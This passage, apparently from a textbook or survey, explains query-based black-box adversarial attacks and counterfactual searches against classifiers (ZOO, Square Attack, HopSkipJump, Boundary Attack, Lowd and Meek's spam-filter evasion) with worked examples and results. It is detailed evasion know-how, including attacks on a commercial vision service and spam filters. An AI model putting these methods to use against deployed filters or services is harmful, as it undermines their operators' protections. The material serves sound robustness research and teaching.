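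On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks changed the label of every image. The average straight-line distance between the original and changed images was 1.50 for ZOO and 1.48 for the white-box attack on handwritten digits, and 0.20 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10. But ZOO could use up to 768,000 queries per digit for each penalty weight it tried.

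For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched over a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to full size, which cut the number of features from 268,203 to 3,072. With a limit of 384,000 queries per image, they succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images at an average distance of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all 150 at an average distance of 0.37.

They also tried to make the network label a bagel as a grand piano. The small noise image was not flexible enough for this, so they enlarged it in stages to 128 by 128 pixels and concentrated on the regions where the noise had already changed most. The label changed after about 3.9 million queries.

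### Random directions

Instead of changing one feature, a searcher can change all of them at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, estimated gradients this way, using a method called natural evolution strategies. With n directions u₁ to uₙ and a small step σ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] uᵢ.

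The fraction is the slope of the score in direction uᵢ, so the estimate is an average of the directions, weighted by their slopes. Each entry of each direction is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose the refused applicant draws the direction (1, −0.5). The bank's linear score rises by 3 − 2 = 1 per unit in that direction, and multiplying the direction by this slope gives her gradient estimate, (1, −0.5). The true gradient is (3, 4), so her estimate has the wrong sign for savings, but a step along it still raises the score. The opposite direction would have given a slope of −1 and the same estimate.

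How well the estimate aligns with the true gradient g depends on the number of features, d. Split each random direction into a part aᵢ along the gradient and d − 1 parts across it. The slope in direction i is ‖g‖aᵢ. Along the gradient, the estimate is ‖g‖ times the average of aᵢ², which is about ‖g‖. In each direction across it, the estimate is ‖g‖ times an average of n products of two independent draws. Those products have mean 0 and variance 1, so their average has variance 1/n. Over all d − 1 directions, the squared errors add up to about ‖g‖²(d − 1)/n. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is the part along the gradient divided by the whole length:

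cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n) ≈ √(n/(n + d)).

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. With 100 directions on a 224 by 224 colour image, the cosine is about 0.026, or an angle of 88.5 degrees. On a linear score, a searcher who follows the estimate has to travel 1/cosine times the shortest distance to reach the boundary:

| Directions | Queries | Cosine | Length of perturbation, relative to the shortest |
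|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.026 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 150,528 | 301,056 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

For a linear score, finite differences would give the exact gradient with half the queries listed in the last row. A small number of random directions is also no better than the same number of single features. If the searcher measures n features chosen at random and ignores the rest, the squared cosine averages n/d, almost the same as for n random directions.

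Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than ZOO. They attacked 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, choosing a random target label for each image and letting every pixel value change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They succeeded on 99.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, with an average of 4,910 queries, and on 99.2% of the ImageNet images, with an average of 24,780. A likely reason for the difference, which better alignment can't explain, is that they fixed a generous limit on the perturbation and stopped once the label changed, whereas ZOO tried to make the perturbation as small as possible.

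### Why poor estimates are good enough

The limit of 0.05 on each input value allows a large total change. If all 268,203 of Inception-v3's input values change by 0.05, the straight-line distance is 25.9, about 70 times the average distance that the white-box attack needed in the ZOO experiments. On a linear score, a perturbation that long reaches the boundary if its cosine with the gradient is only 0.014. Searching 56 random directions, which takes 112 queries, would be enough to find such a perturbation. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a few hundred queries can be enough.

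Taking many small steps also helps. Each step moves a little along the gradient and much more across it, but the movements along the gradient add up, while those across it point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Taking 100 steps, each using 100 new directions, works as well as taking one step using 10,000 if the score is linear, and usually better if it is curved, because the searcher measures the slopes again after every step.

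A smaller search space improves the alignment. In ZOO's 3,072 dimensions, a gradient estimate from 100 random directions has a cosine of about 0.18 with the part of the gradient that lies in that space. The benefit depends on how large that part is. For images it can be large, because networks respond strongly to patterns that extend over neighbouring pixels.

### Keeping whatever helps

The applicant's hill climbing checks every neighbour before each move, which would take 301,056 queries per move on a 224 by 224 image. SimBA, the method of Guo and colleagues, keeps the first improvement it finds. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction. If the confidence in the correct label falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it never uses that direction again.

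With a step of 0.5, the applicant would add income and reach a score of −1.5, then add savings and reach 0.5, where the bank accepts her. All directions in the set are at right angles to one another, so T accepted steps of length ε produce a perturbation of length √T × ε, which here is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. With a step of 0.4, she would end at (1.4, 1.4), where the bank still refuses her and there are no directions left to try. Running out of directions is less of a problem with 150,528 features.

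The directions can be single pixel values or cosine waves that vary slowly across the image. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, stepping one way or the other along a slow wave lowered the confidence in the correct label for 98% of the waves sampled, compared with 73% of single pixel values. Over 1,000 images, using waves instead of single pixel values reduced the average number of queries from 1,665 to 1,283 and the average distance from 3.98 to 3.06. The success rates were similar, at 97.8% with waves and 98.6% with pixel values.

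When Guo and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, restricting the search to slow waves left about 2.5% of images unsolved after 60,000 queries, although the pixel version solved them all. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the slow waves brought no advantage.

They also tested the pixel version on Google's commercial service with 50 images. An attack counted as successful if it removed the service's original top three labels. About 70% succeeded within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image.

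### Squares and stripes

If a score is linear and no feature may change by more than a fixed amount, the highest score is at a corner of the permitted region, where every feature has moved by the full amount. With a limit of 0.5, for example, the applicant's best point is (1.5, 1.5). *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea. It moves pixel values up or down only by the full limit, except where that would take them outside the range of an image.

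The search first covers the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and with randomly chosen signs. In each round it places a square at a random position, picks a new sign for each colour channel inside it, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 50 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image.

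Changing pixels in squares suits convolutional networks, which begin by passing small filters over the image. A 3 by 3 filter responds most strongly when all nine pixels change in a helpful way. If a searcher may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and pixels scattered at random usually contain none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how the pattern of pixel changes affects the number of queries, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Arranging the changed pixels in squares reduced the average to 153, and using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so at least half of the images needed only the opening stripes and no search.

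The following results for ImageNet are now history, but they show how quickly the number of queries fell:

| Method | Goal | Average queries | Success | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% | Average L2 of 1.20 |
| Random directions (2017) | A chosen label | 24,780 | 99.2% | L∞ of at most 0.05 |
| SimBA, pixels (2019) | Any wrong label | 1,665 | 98.6% | Average L2 of 3.98 |
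| Square Attack on Inception-v3 (2019) | Any wrong label | 197 | 99.7% | L∞ of at most 0.05 |

Part of the fall in queries comes from allowing larger perturbations. Square Attack also has a version that limits straight-line distance. With a limit of 5, it needed 616 queries on ResNet-50, more than eight times as many as with the L∞ limit of 0.05. ZOO used far more queries than that, but its perturbations were about a quarter as large.

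Square Attack can also beat searches that have more access. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier whose gradients were known to be misleading for L2 attacks. With changes to each digit limited to an L2 distance of 2.5, a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly labelled, while one run of Square Attack, with at most 10,000 queries per digit, left 2.4%.

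### Fitting a local model

A searcher can also use the scores she has seen to build a simple formula for the score near her current point, then use the formula to choose her next query. BOBYQA, a general-purpose optimiser that Michael Powell published in 2009, fits a quadratic:

m(x + p) = a + c·p + ½ pᵀMp.

Here p is the proposed step, a is a constant, c holds the slopes and M describes the curvature. The program minimises this formula inside a trust region, the neighbourhood where the formula should fit well. It then queries the new point and updates the formula.

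With two features, the formula has six unknown numbers, so six well-placed queries determine it. The formula would then match the bank's curved score, x₁x₂ − 4, exactly, and a customer could calculate without further queries that (2, 2) is the closest crossing. But an image with 150,528 features would require about 11 billion queries. BOBYQA uses fewer by changing M as little as possible from one update to the next, but it still becomes impractical with thousands of features.

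In *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) therefore applied it to small batches of pixels or pixel blocks, starting with those in high-contrast areas. They found that a linear formula worked as well as a quadratic one and took fewer queries to set up. Their attack is closer to ZOO than one would expect from its name, because it measures the slopes of about 50 features and moves to the edge of the permitted region within a few steps.

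They reported that BOBYQA beat Square Attack when the permitted perturbation was small or the network had a defence. Their larger comparison, *An empirical study of derivative-free-optimization algorithms for targeted black-box attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2021), qualified this. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack did best even when the perturbation limit was 0.005. It succeeded in 20% of attacks within 3,000 queries, 1.5 times as often as BOBYQA. On ImageNet, BOBYQA did better than Square Attack at the smallest limit.

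The ranking of the methods changed again on a network trained on adversarial examples. With a limit of 0.1 and 15,000 queries per ImageNet image, Square Attack succeeded in only 7% of attacks on such a network, BOBYQA in 24% and Parsimonious in 33%. Parsimonious starts with every pixel at its lower limit and raises blocks of pixels when this helps. A developer who tests a defence with Square Attack alone could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

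### Results from 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is still the leading method. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), it succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet images with an average of 221 queries on Inception-v3, and on 99.9% with an average of 204 on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that doesn't depend on convolutional filters. However, the median was 102 queries on the transformer, up from 31 on Inception-v3, which suggests that the opening stripes work less well on transformers. A new method called RIBA used more queries on average but far fewer on the hardest 5% of images, where Square Attack needed 2,779.

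*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) keeps the squares but changes the search, moving a small group of candidates together through the space of possible squares. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) doesn't use squares and finds much smaller perturbations than Square Attack, but it succeeds less often on ImageNet. This is the same trade-off as before, and it matters more to someone who wants the closest counterfactual than to an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size.

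*Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) presents Royer's work with Bastien Cavarretta on direct search with mathematical guarantees. Their search tries a set of directions from the current point. If a step in one of them improves the objective enough, the search takes that step and doubles the step size. Otherwise it stays where it is and halves the step size.

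The guarantee depends on the set's cosine measure, which is the largest alignment that at least one of its directions is sure to have, whatever the gradient. With a step up and a step down for each of d features, the measure is 1/√d. For the applicant this is 0.71, and the best alignment with her actual gradient is slightly higher, at 0.8. The proven limit on queries grows with the number of directions divided by the square of the measure, so 2d directions give a limit that grows with d². A single random direction and its opposite also typically have an alignment of about 1/√d, but trying them takes only two queries, so the limit grows with d.

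Royer considers even this too slow for images, so the two researchers also restrict the perturbation to low-rank patterns. These are sums of a few grids, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. A 32 by 32 grid of rank 3 takes 192 numbers to describe instead of 1,024. They tested this on 75 CIFAR-10 images with 30,720 queries each, enough for ten one-sided gradients. A fixed set of directions worked well at low rank, and random directions worked better as the rank rose. This makes sense, since a grid of rank 16 takes 1,024 numbers to describe, as many as the full grid. The results are preliminary and measure whether the search reached a target value of the objective, not how close the crossing was.

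None of these methods guarantees the closest crossing. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that the problem has many local optima and many dimensions. Even so, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest attacks that use confidence values need dozens of queries, compared with thousands for attacks that see only decisions.

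### Evolving counterfactuals

Explanation methods use the same kind of search. *CERTIFAI* (2019) introduced a method of the same name, which keeps a population of candidates that receive a different decision and uses a genetic algorithm to bring them closer to the original input. According to *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a candidate's fitness is 1 divided by its distance from the original. For the applicant, (2, 1) has a fitness of 1, (1, 1.75) has 1.33 and (1.36, 1.48) has 1.67. Her original application would have infinite fitness, so the program must exclude any candidate the bank refuses.

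*CERTIFAI* also treats its counterfactuals as adversarial examples, and scores a model as more robust the further they are from the original inputs. This score can be too high, because the genetic algorithm may miss the closest counterfactual and overstate the distance.

A fitness based on distance alone also ignores how many features change. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (2024) adds a limit on that number. MOC, the multi-objective method of Dandl and colleagues, doesn't need a limit chosen in advance. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), MOC ranks candidates with NSGA-II, which compares them on four objectives separately. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the applicant cares about straight-line distance and the number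 of features changed, (1, 1.75) beats (2, 1), because both change one feature and the first is closer. However, (1, 1.75) doesn't beat (1.36, 1.48), which is closer but changes two features, so she would see both.

MOC also favours candidates that differ from one another, as *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) describes. The same survey covers GeCo, a genetic algorithm that lets the user rule out impossible changes. If GeCo has too few successful candidates, it keeps some that lie just short of the decision boundary.

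Evolutionary search is useful for loan applications, but it may not scale well to images. In the 2021 comparison by Ughi and colleagues, GenAttack, which uses an evolutionary search, had the lowest success rate in almost every setting. A developer who wants counterfactuals for images may do better with a method designed for attacks.

People affected by a decision could use such methods too. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users who change their inputs to correct a platform's harmful mistakes. It uses Square Attack to represent a user who does this alone and can see the platform's probabilities. In a test on small photographs with 500 queries per person, a group of 37 people who pooled their queries did better than people working alone.

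## Searching with the decision alone

When the bank reports only its decisions, hill climbing stalls at the applicant's starting point. She learns more from one refused application and one accepted application than from any number of nearby refusals, because the decision boundary must cross the line between the two. Most searches that use only decisions therefore start from an input that already receives the other decision, however far away, and move it closer to the original.

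The basic tool is bisection. The searcher tests the midpoint between a refused and an accepted input, keeps the half whose ends get different decisions, and repeats. Each query halves the interval containing the point where the decision changes.

### Twenty queries for a loan

Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) faces the bank's linear score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and knows that the bank would accept her with 8 more units of either income or savings. To find out how much income she needs, she tries 4 extra units, then 2, then 1, and the bank accepts all three. It refuses 0.5 and the next six amounts she tries, which increase to 0.992. These ten queries place the crossing for income between 0.992 and 1, and ten more place the crossing for savings between 0.742 and 0.75.

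Because the score is linear, two crossings determine the whole boundary. The points (2, 1) and (1, 1.75) form a right triangle with (1, 1). Its short sides are 1 and 0.75, its long side is 1.25, and the distance from the right angle to the long side is 1 × 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The nearest point on that side is (1.36, 1.48), which is also DeepFool's answer. She found it without testing any application that changed both features. Using the last refused amounts instead would have given 0.594, which is a small error.

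With more features, if the crossing along feature i lies at a distance aᵢ, the closest crossing is at a distance of 1/√(Σ 1/aᵢ²). The number of queries for a linear score then depends on access as follows:

| Access | The applicant | d features | Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores | 3 | d + 1 | 150,529 |
| Decisions only | 20 | About d × log₂(range/precision) | About 1.5 million |

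The range is the length of the interval she starts with, here 8, and the precision is the error she will accept, here 0.01. Each decision gives her only one binary digit, so she needs about ten decisions where one score, which has many digits, would be enough. For an error of 0.0001, she would need 17 decisions per feature.

The figure for images is only a rough indication of scale. Changing a single pixel rarely changes the label, so most features have no crossing of the decision boundary to find. The searcher also has to move a feature with a negative weight in the opposite direction, which adds queries when the sign is unknown.

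### Boundary Attack

For images, Brendel and colleagues introduced a search that doesn't try to measure every feature. Their Boundary Attack works like this:

1. Start from an input with a different label. If any wrong label will do, the program draws random pixel values until the network changes its answer. If the goal is a particular label, it starts from a picture that has that label.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
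3. If the label is still different, take a small step towards the original and test again.
4. If the label is still different after both steps, keep the new point. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

The program adjusts both step sizes during the search. Near a flat boundary, about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the far side, so if many fewer do, the program shortens them. It also shortens the inward step when inward steps fail too often, and the search has converged when the inward step shrinks to zero.

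Suppose the applicant starts from (2, 1), at a distance of 1 from (1, 1). A sideways step to (1.96, 1.28) keeps that distance, and the bank accepts her. She then moves a fifth of the way towards (1, 1), to (1.768, 1.224), and the bank accepts her again, so two queries have reduced the distance to 0.8. If she had stepped in the opposite direction, to (1.96, 0.72), the bank would have refused her and she would have stayed at (2, 1). If she repeats the successful move from her new point, she ends with a score of −0.005. The bank refuses her, and she has to discard the whole move despite the narrow miss.

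The Boundary Attack is slow but finds small perturbations. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, its typical perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings, which were probably not its best, since it did worse than DeepFool on all three ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool.

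Hiding or flattening the gradient has no direct effect on a search that never uses it. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, which makes probabilities too extreme for a gradient search to use. A simple gradient attack failed completely on the distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack still succeeded. They describe its perturbations as "fairly similar" in size with and without the defence, which is accurate for handwritten digits, where the distance grew by 8%, but not for CIFAR-10, where it grew by about half.

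They also ran the attack ten times on one image and found two different end points at similar distances. Like the other searches, the attack can settle in a local minimum.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure also says something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Each round of their search has three parts:

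1. Bisect between the current point and the original until the point is very close to the boundary, but still on the far side.
2. Try many short steps in random directions from there. Add up the directions that keep the new label, subtract those that lose it, and use the result as an estimate of the gradient's direction.
3. Step in that direction, away from the boundary. In round t, the first step to try is the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the program halves it until the new label holds.

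The third part moves the search further into the accepted region and sideways, so the next bisection reaches the boundary at a point closer to the start. Suppose the applicant started at (1, 1), is now at (2, 1), and has estimated the direction exactly. She steps one unit along it to (2.6, 1.8), then bisects back towards (1, 1) and reaches the boundary at (1.6, 1.3), which is 0.671 from the start. The next two rounds reduce this distance to 0.623 and 0.609. If the boundary were straight, she could bisect from (1, 1) along the estimated direction and immediately reach the closest point, at a distance of 0.6, but on a curved boundary the direction estimated at (2, 1) may not lead to the closest crossing.

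Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. The table shows median straight-line distances from the original:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

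They also write that HopSkipJump matches white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. But this compares HopSkipJump aiming for any wrong label with a Carlini–Wagner attack aiming for a chosen one, which is harder. When both aimed for a chosen label, HopSkipJump's distance from the original image was still 11.0 after 20,000 queries, while the white-box attack's averaged 0.96. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, HopSkipJump did match the white-box attack's distance for chosen labels after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

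They proved that a version of the search with exact gradients converges to a stationary point, where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. That point may be only a local minimum. The proof requires first steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t, so it doesn't cover the rule they use in practice.

### What a yes or no is worth at the boundary

HopSkipJump's second part resembles the random-direction estimate for scores, except that each direction gets a weight of +1 or −1 instead of its slope. At (2, 1), for example, more income and more savings both keep the applicant accepted, so both directions get a weight of +1 and the estimate is (1, 1). Using scores would give slopes of 3 and 4, but the cosine between (1, 1) and the true gradient is still 0.99.

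The loss in many dimensions is also small. Suppose the point is exactly on a flat boundary and we test n random directions uᵢ in d dimensions. As before, aᵢ is the part of uᵢ that lies along the gradient. The answer for direction i is the sign of aᵢ, so the estimate is the average of sign(aᵢ) × uᵢ.

Along the gradient, this is the average of |aᵢ|, which is about √(2/π), or 0.80. Across the gradient, the squared errors add up to about (d − 1)/n, the same as for scores when the gradient has a length of 1. Dividing the part along the gradient by the whole length gives

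cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (π/2)(d − 1)/n).

The formula for scores is the same but without the factor π/2, so a searcher who sees only decisions needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions to reach the same alignment as one who sees scores. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 157 yes-or-no answers give the same alignment as 100 measured slopes.

We can check the ratio by choosing directions at right angles to one another. The squared cosine then averages n/d with scores and, when d is large, about (2/π) × n/d with decisions, so the ratio is again π/2.

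Decisions look even better when we count queries. The estimate for scores in the previous section used two queries per direction, one on each side of the current point. With decisions, the second answer at a flat boundary is always the opposite of the first, so one query per direction is enough. An estimate from decisions therefore needs 21% fewer queries than one from two-sided slopes. It needs about 57% more than one from one-sided slopes, which take one query per direction plus one for the starting point.

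The comparison holds only for rough estimates. With d + 1 scores, a searcher can calculate the gradient of a linear score exactly. With d decisions in orthogonal directions, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.80 with the true gradient, an angle of 37 degrees. Using ten random directions per feature raises the cosine only to 0.93. An applicant who needs an accurate estimate does better by bisecting along each feature.

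### Staying close enough to the boundary

The derivation also assumes that the point lies exactly on the boundary, but bisection only brings it close. If the point is too far inside the accepted region, nearly every short step keeps the new label, so the answers provide almost no information. A search with access to scores avoids this problem because it can measure a slope anywhere.

How close is close enough depends on how far a random step moves towards the boundary or away from it. For a step of length δ in d dimensions, this is typically δ/√d, because most of the step goes sideways. Extending the derivation to a point at some distance from a flat boundary gives these results, provided that the searcher subtracts the average answer from each answer before adding up the directions, as HopSkipJump does:

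| Distance from the boundary, in units of δ/√d | Directions needed, compared with scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 7.6 times |
| 3 | 69 times |
| 4 | About 1,800 times |

Subtracting the average makes a large difference. Without it, the figure at a distance of 2 would be 86.

HopSkipJump bisects until the distance is at most one unit, which keeps the factor between 1.57 and 2.3. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this takes about 26 queries per round. Round t also uses 100√t queries on random directions. A search of 25,000 queries lasts about 50 rounds, so bisection accounts for about 5% of the total. Most of the queries go into estimating directions, as they do when the search has access to scores.

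The main disadvantage of decisions is that they are informative only near the boundary. A searcher who sees only decisions therefore has to start far from the original image and return to the boundary before she can estimate each new direction. With scores, she could start at the original image and take many small steps, using a few queries for each and checking whether it helped.

Curvature adds a second difficulty, because long test steps give a biased estimate on a curved boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved a bound on this bias and therefore make δ proportional to 1/d. But shorter steps require the point to be closer to the boundary. At a distance of 10 from a 224 by 224 original, a step set by their formula changes a typical pixel value by less than 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in increments of about 0.004, so if a service accepts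 only such files, nearly all the test images would round to the same picture. An attacker would then need much longer test steps and have to accept more bias.

### Growing Spheres

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, a method for explaining decisions to people who know nothing about the classifier and have no data except their own case. It also uses only decisions, but it searches outward from the original input. It first tests random points in a small ball around the input. If any receive a different decision, it halves the radius and tests again. Once none do, it tests a series of thin shells, each further out, until it finds a different decision.

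It then simplifies the result by resetting the feature with the smallest change to its original value and checking that the decision is still different. It repeats this until a reset would restore the original decision.

Laugel and colleagues used shells 0.001 wide with 10,000 points in each. At these settings, the applicant would need about 600 shells and six million queries to reach the boundary 0.6 away, compared with 20 queries for bisection. She would end very close to (1.36, 1.48). The simplification step wouldn't help her, because resetting her income to 1 would leave a score of about −1.08. That step can only remove changes, so it can't find (1, 1.75), where a larger change in savings makes the change in income unnecessary.

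Removing changes worked better in their own test. They used a random forest with 58 features to predict whether a news article would be shared more than 1,400 times. No explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

Searching outward has a more serious weakness in high dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. A shell's radius must therefore be much larger than the distance to the boundary before a random point on the shell is likely to cross. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and a flat boundary, a shell of 10,000 random points contains one crossing on average when its radius is about 7.5 times the shortest distance. Testing many thin shells may find a crossing somewhat earlier, but it would still be several times farther away than the nearest one. Bisecting back towards the original would reduce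 that distance with a few extra queries.

### How many queries the theory requires

None of these three methods guarantees an answer close to the best one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave such a guarantee for linear classifiers, with spam filters in mind. They assumed that the attacker knows the features, can submit any combination of values, and has one input from each class. They measured the size of a change by a weighted L1 distance.

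In their method, the attacker starts with the refused input and changes its features, one at a time, to the accepted input's values. When the decision changes, the feature just changed must affect it. The attacker bisects on that feature to reach the boundary, moves the feature back by one unit, and then measures how far each of the other features must move to cross the boundary again.

If the applicant has (3, 3) as her accepted example, raising her income to 3 changes the decision, and bisection then takes her to (2, 1). Lowering her income by one unit returns her to (1, 1), where she needs 0.75 more units of savings to be accepted. A unit of savings therefore counts 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as much as a unit of income, which matches the true ratio of 4 to 3. Under L1 distance, the smallest change that gets her accepted alters only savings, because savings have the most weight per unit of distance.

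Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes within any chosen percentage of the smallest change that gets past the filter, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. Yes-or-no features are harder because they have no range of values to bisect. Even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But Lowd and Meek proved that if every change counts equally, an attacker can succeed with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries. The attacker starts from an accepted message and undoes changes one by one, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the message.

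They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. The cost was never more than 50% above the minimum. These results exclude the 16% of runs on the first filter and 28% on the second in which the attacker never found a word that changed the decision.

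*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; published in a journal in 2012) extended the theory to curved boundaries. It assumed that one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. The results depend on which class is convex.

Suppose first that the class of the original input is convex. For example, when the bank accepts anyone with an income or savings of at least 2, the refused applicants fill a rectangular region. Under L1 distance, the points within a given distance of the applicant form a diamond with four corners. If the bank refuses all four corners, it also refuses everything inside, because the refused class is convex. The applicant can therefore bisect on the size of the diamond. With d features there are 2d corners, and an improved version of this search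 needs on the order of L + √L × d queries, where L is the number of bisection steps. This is close to the best possible, since no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of d and L.

For straight-line distance, the same assumption leads to a very different result. Any method that guarantees an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the shortest distance needs, in the worst case, at least

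((1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within twice the shortest distance takes at least 1.3 million queries, and guaranteeing one within 10% takes about 10³⁷. The refused region might be a ball with a thin slice cut off one side, and only a query inside the slice would reveal it.

This doesn't apply to linear classifiers, where the applicant needed only ten queries per feature. HopSkipJump is consistent with it, because the method comes with no guarantee of how close the distance it finds is to the shortest one.

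If the accepted class is convex instead, as with the bank that requires income times savings to be at least 4, a randomised method works for straight-line distance too. The number of queries it needs grows roughly as d⁵. For 20 features, that is about 3.2 million before constants and logarithms, so the result matters more in theory than in practice.

### Scores, one score and no scores

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on Inception-v3 under three levels of access to its output. Each attack had a randomly chosen target label and could change no pixel value by more than 0.05.

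| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence values for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its confidence value | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but the top confidence value made the attack take about four times as many queries, and hiding that value too multiplied the number by another 54. The last row is based on 100 images and the other two on 1,000.

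When the model returns scores for only its top labels, the attacker can't at first see the score for the chosen label, which isn't among them. The attack therefore starts with an image that already has the chosen label, then alternates between moving that image closer to the original and raising the label's score.

When only labels were available, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the confidence value with a count of how often the network still gave the chosen label after they added random noise to the current image. An image deep inside the chosen class keeps its label under nearly all noise, so the count falls as the image gets closer to the boundary, where noise often changes the label. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) also built a substitute score from decisions, and found that hill climbing on it beat an earlier method that used the classifier's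 real scores.

The figure of 2.7 million queries reflects the method as much as the access. Each substitute value takes many queries, and each gradient estimate takes many substitute values. HopSkipJump uses each answer directly instead. When it aimed for a chosen label on ImageNet, its median L∞ distance was 0.091 after 20,000 queries. This distance is still above the limit of 0.05, and the network was different, but the result suggests that hiding the last confidence value protects a model much less than the 54-fold increase in queries would imply.

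### Results from 2026

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) introduced an evolutionary attack called DACES. Each round, it draws 23 candidate perturbations from a normal distribution, ranks them by length, places those that don't change the label last, and shifts the distribution towards the best. Like Growing Spheres, it begins at the original image and widens its search until a candidate changes the label. It tests only the closest candidate at first and tests more as it nears the boundary, which allows 80% more rounds for the same number of queries.

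They compared it with HopSkipJump and three newer attacks, giving each 30,000 queries per image. The scores below, in thousands, add up the distance over the whole search, so lower is better:

| Attack | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Average of seven ImageNet networks | Average of four CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 214 | 146 | 41 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 218 | 186 | 36 |
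| CGBA | 378 | 103 | 304 | 32 |
| Triangle Attack | 191 | 381 | 257 | 85 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 214 | 380 | 255 | 91 |

DACES had the best average on ImageNet and the best score on four of the seven networks. It was also the fastest attack there, taking 25 seconds per image. CGBA, the next fastest attack that ran on a graphics processor, took 75. The abstract claims the best average performance across ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but both CGBA and HopSkipJump did better than DACES on CIFAR-100 alone. HopSkipJump, by then seven years old, had the best score on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks.

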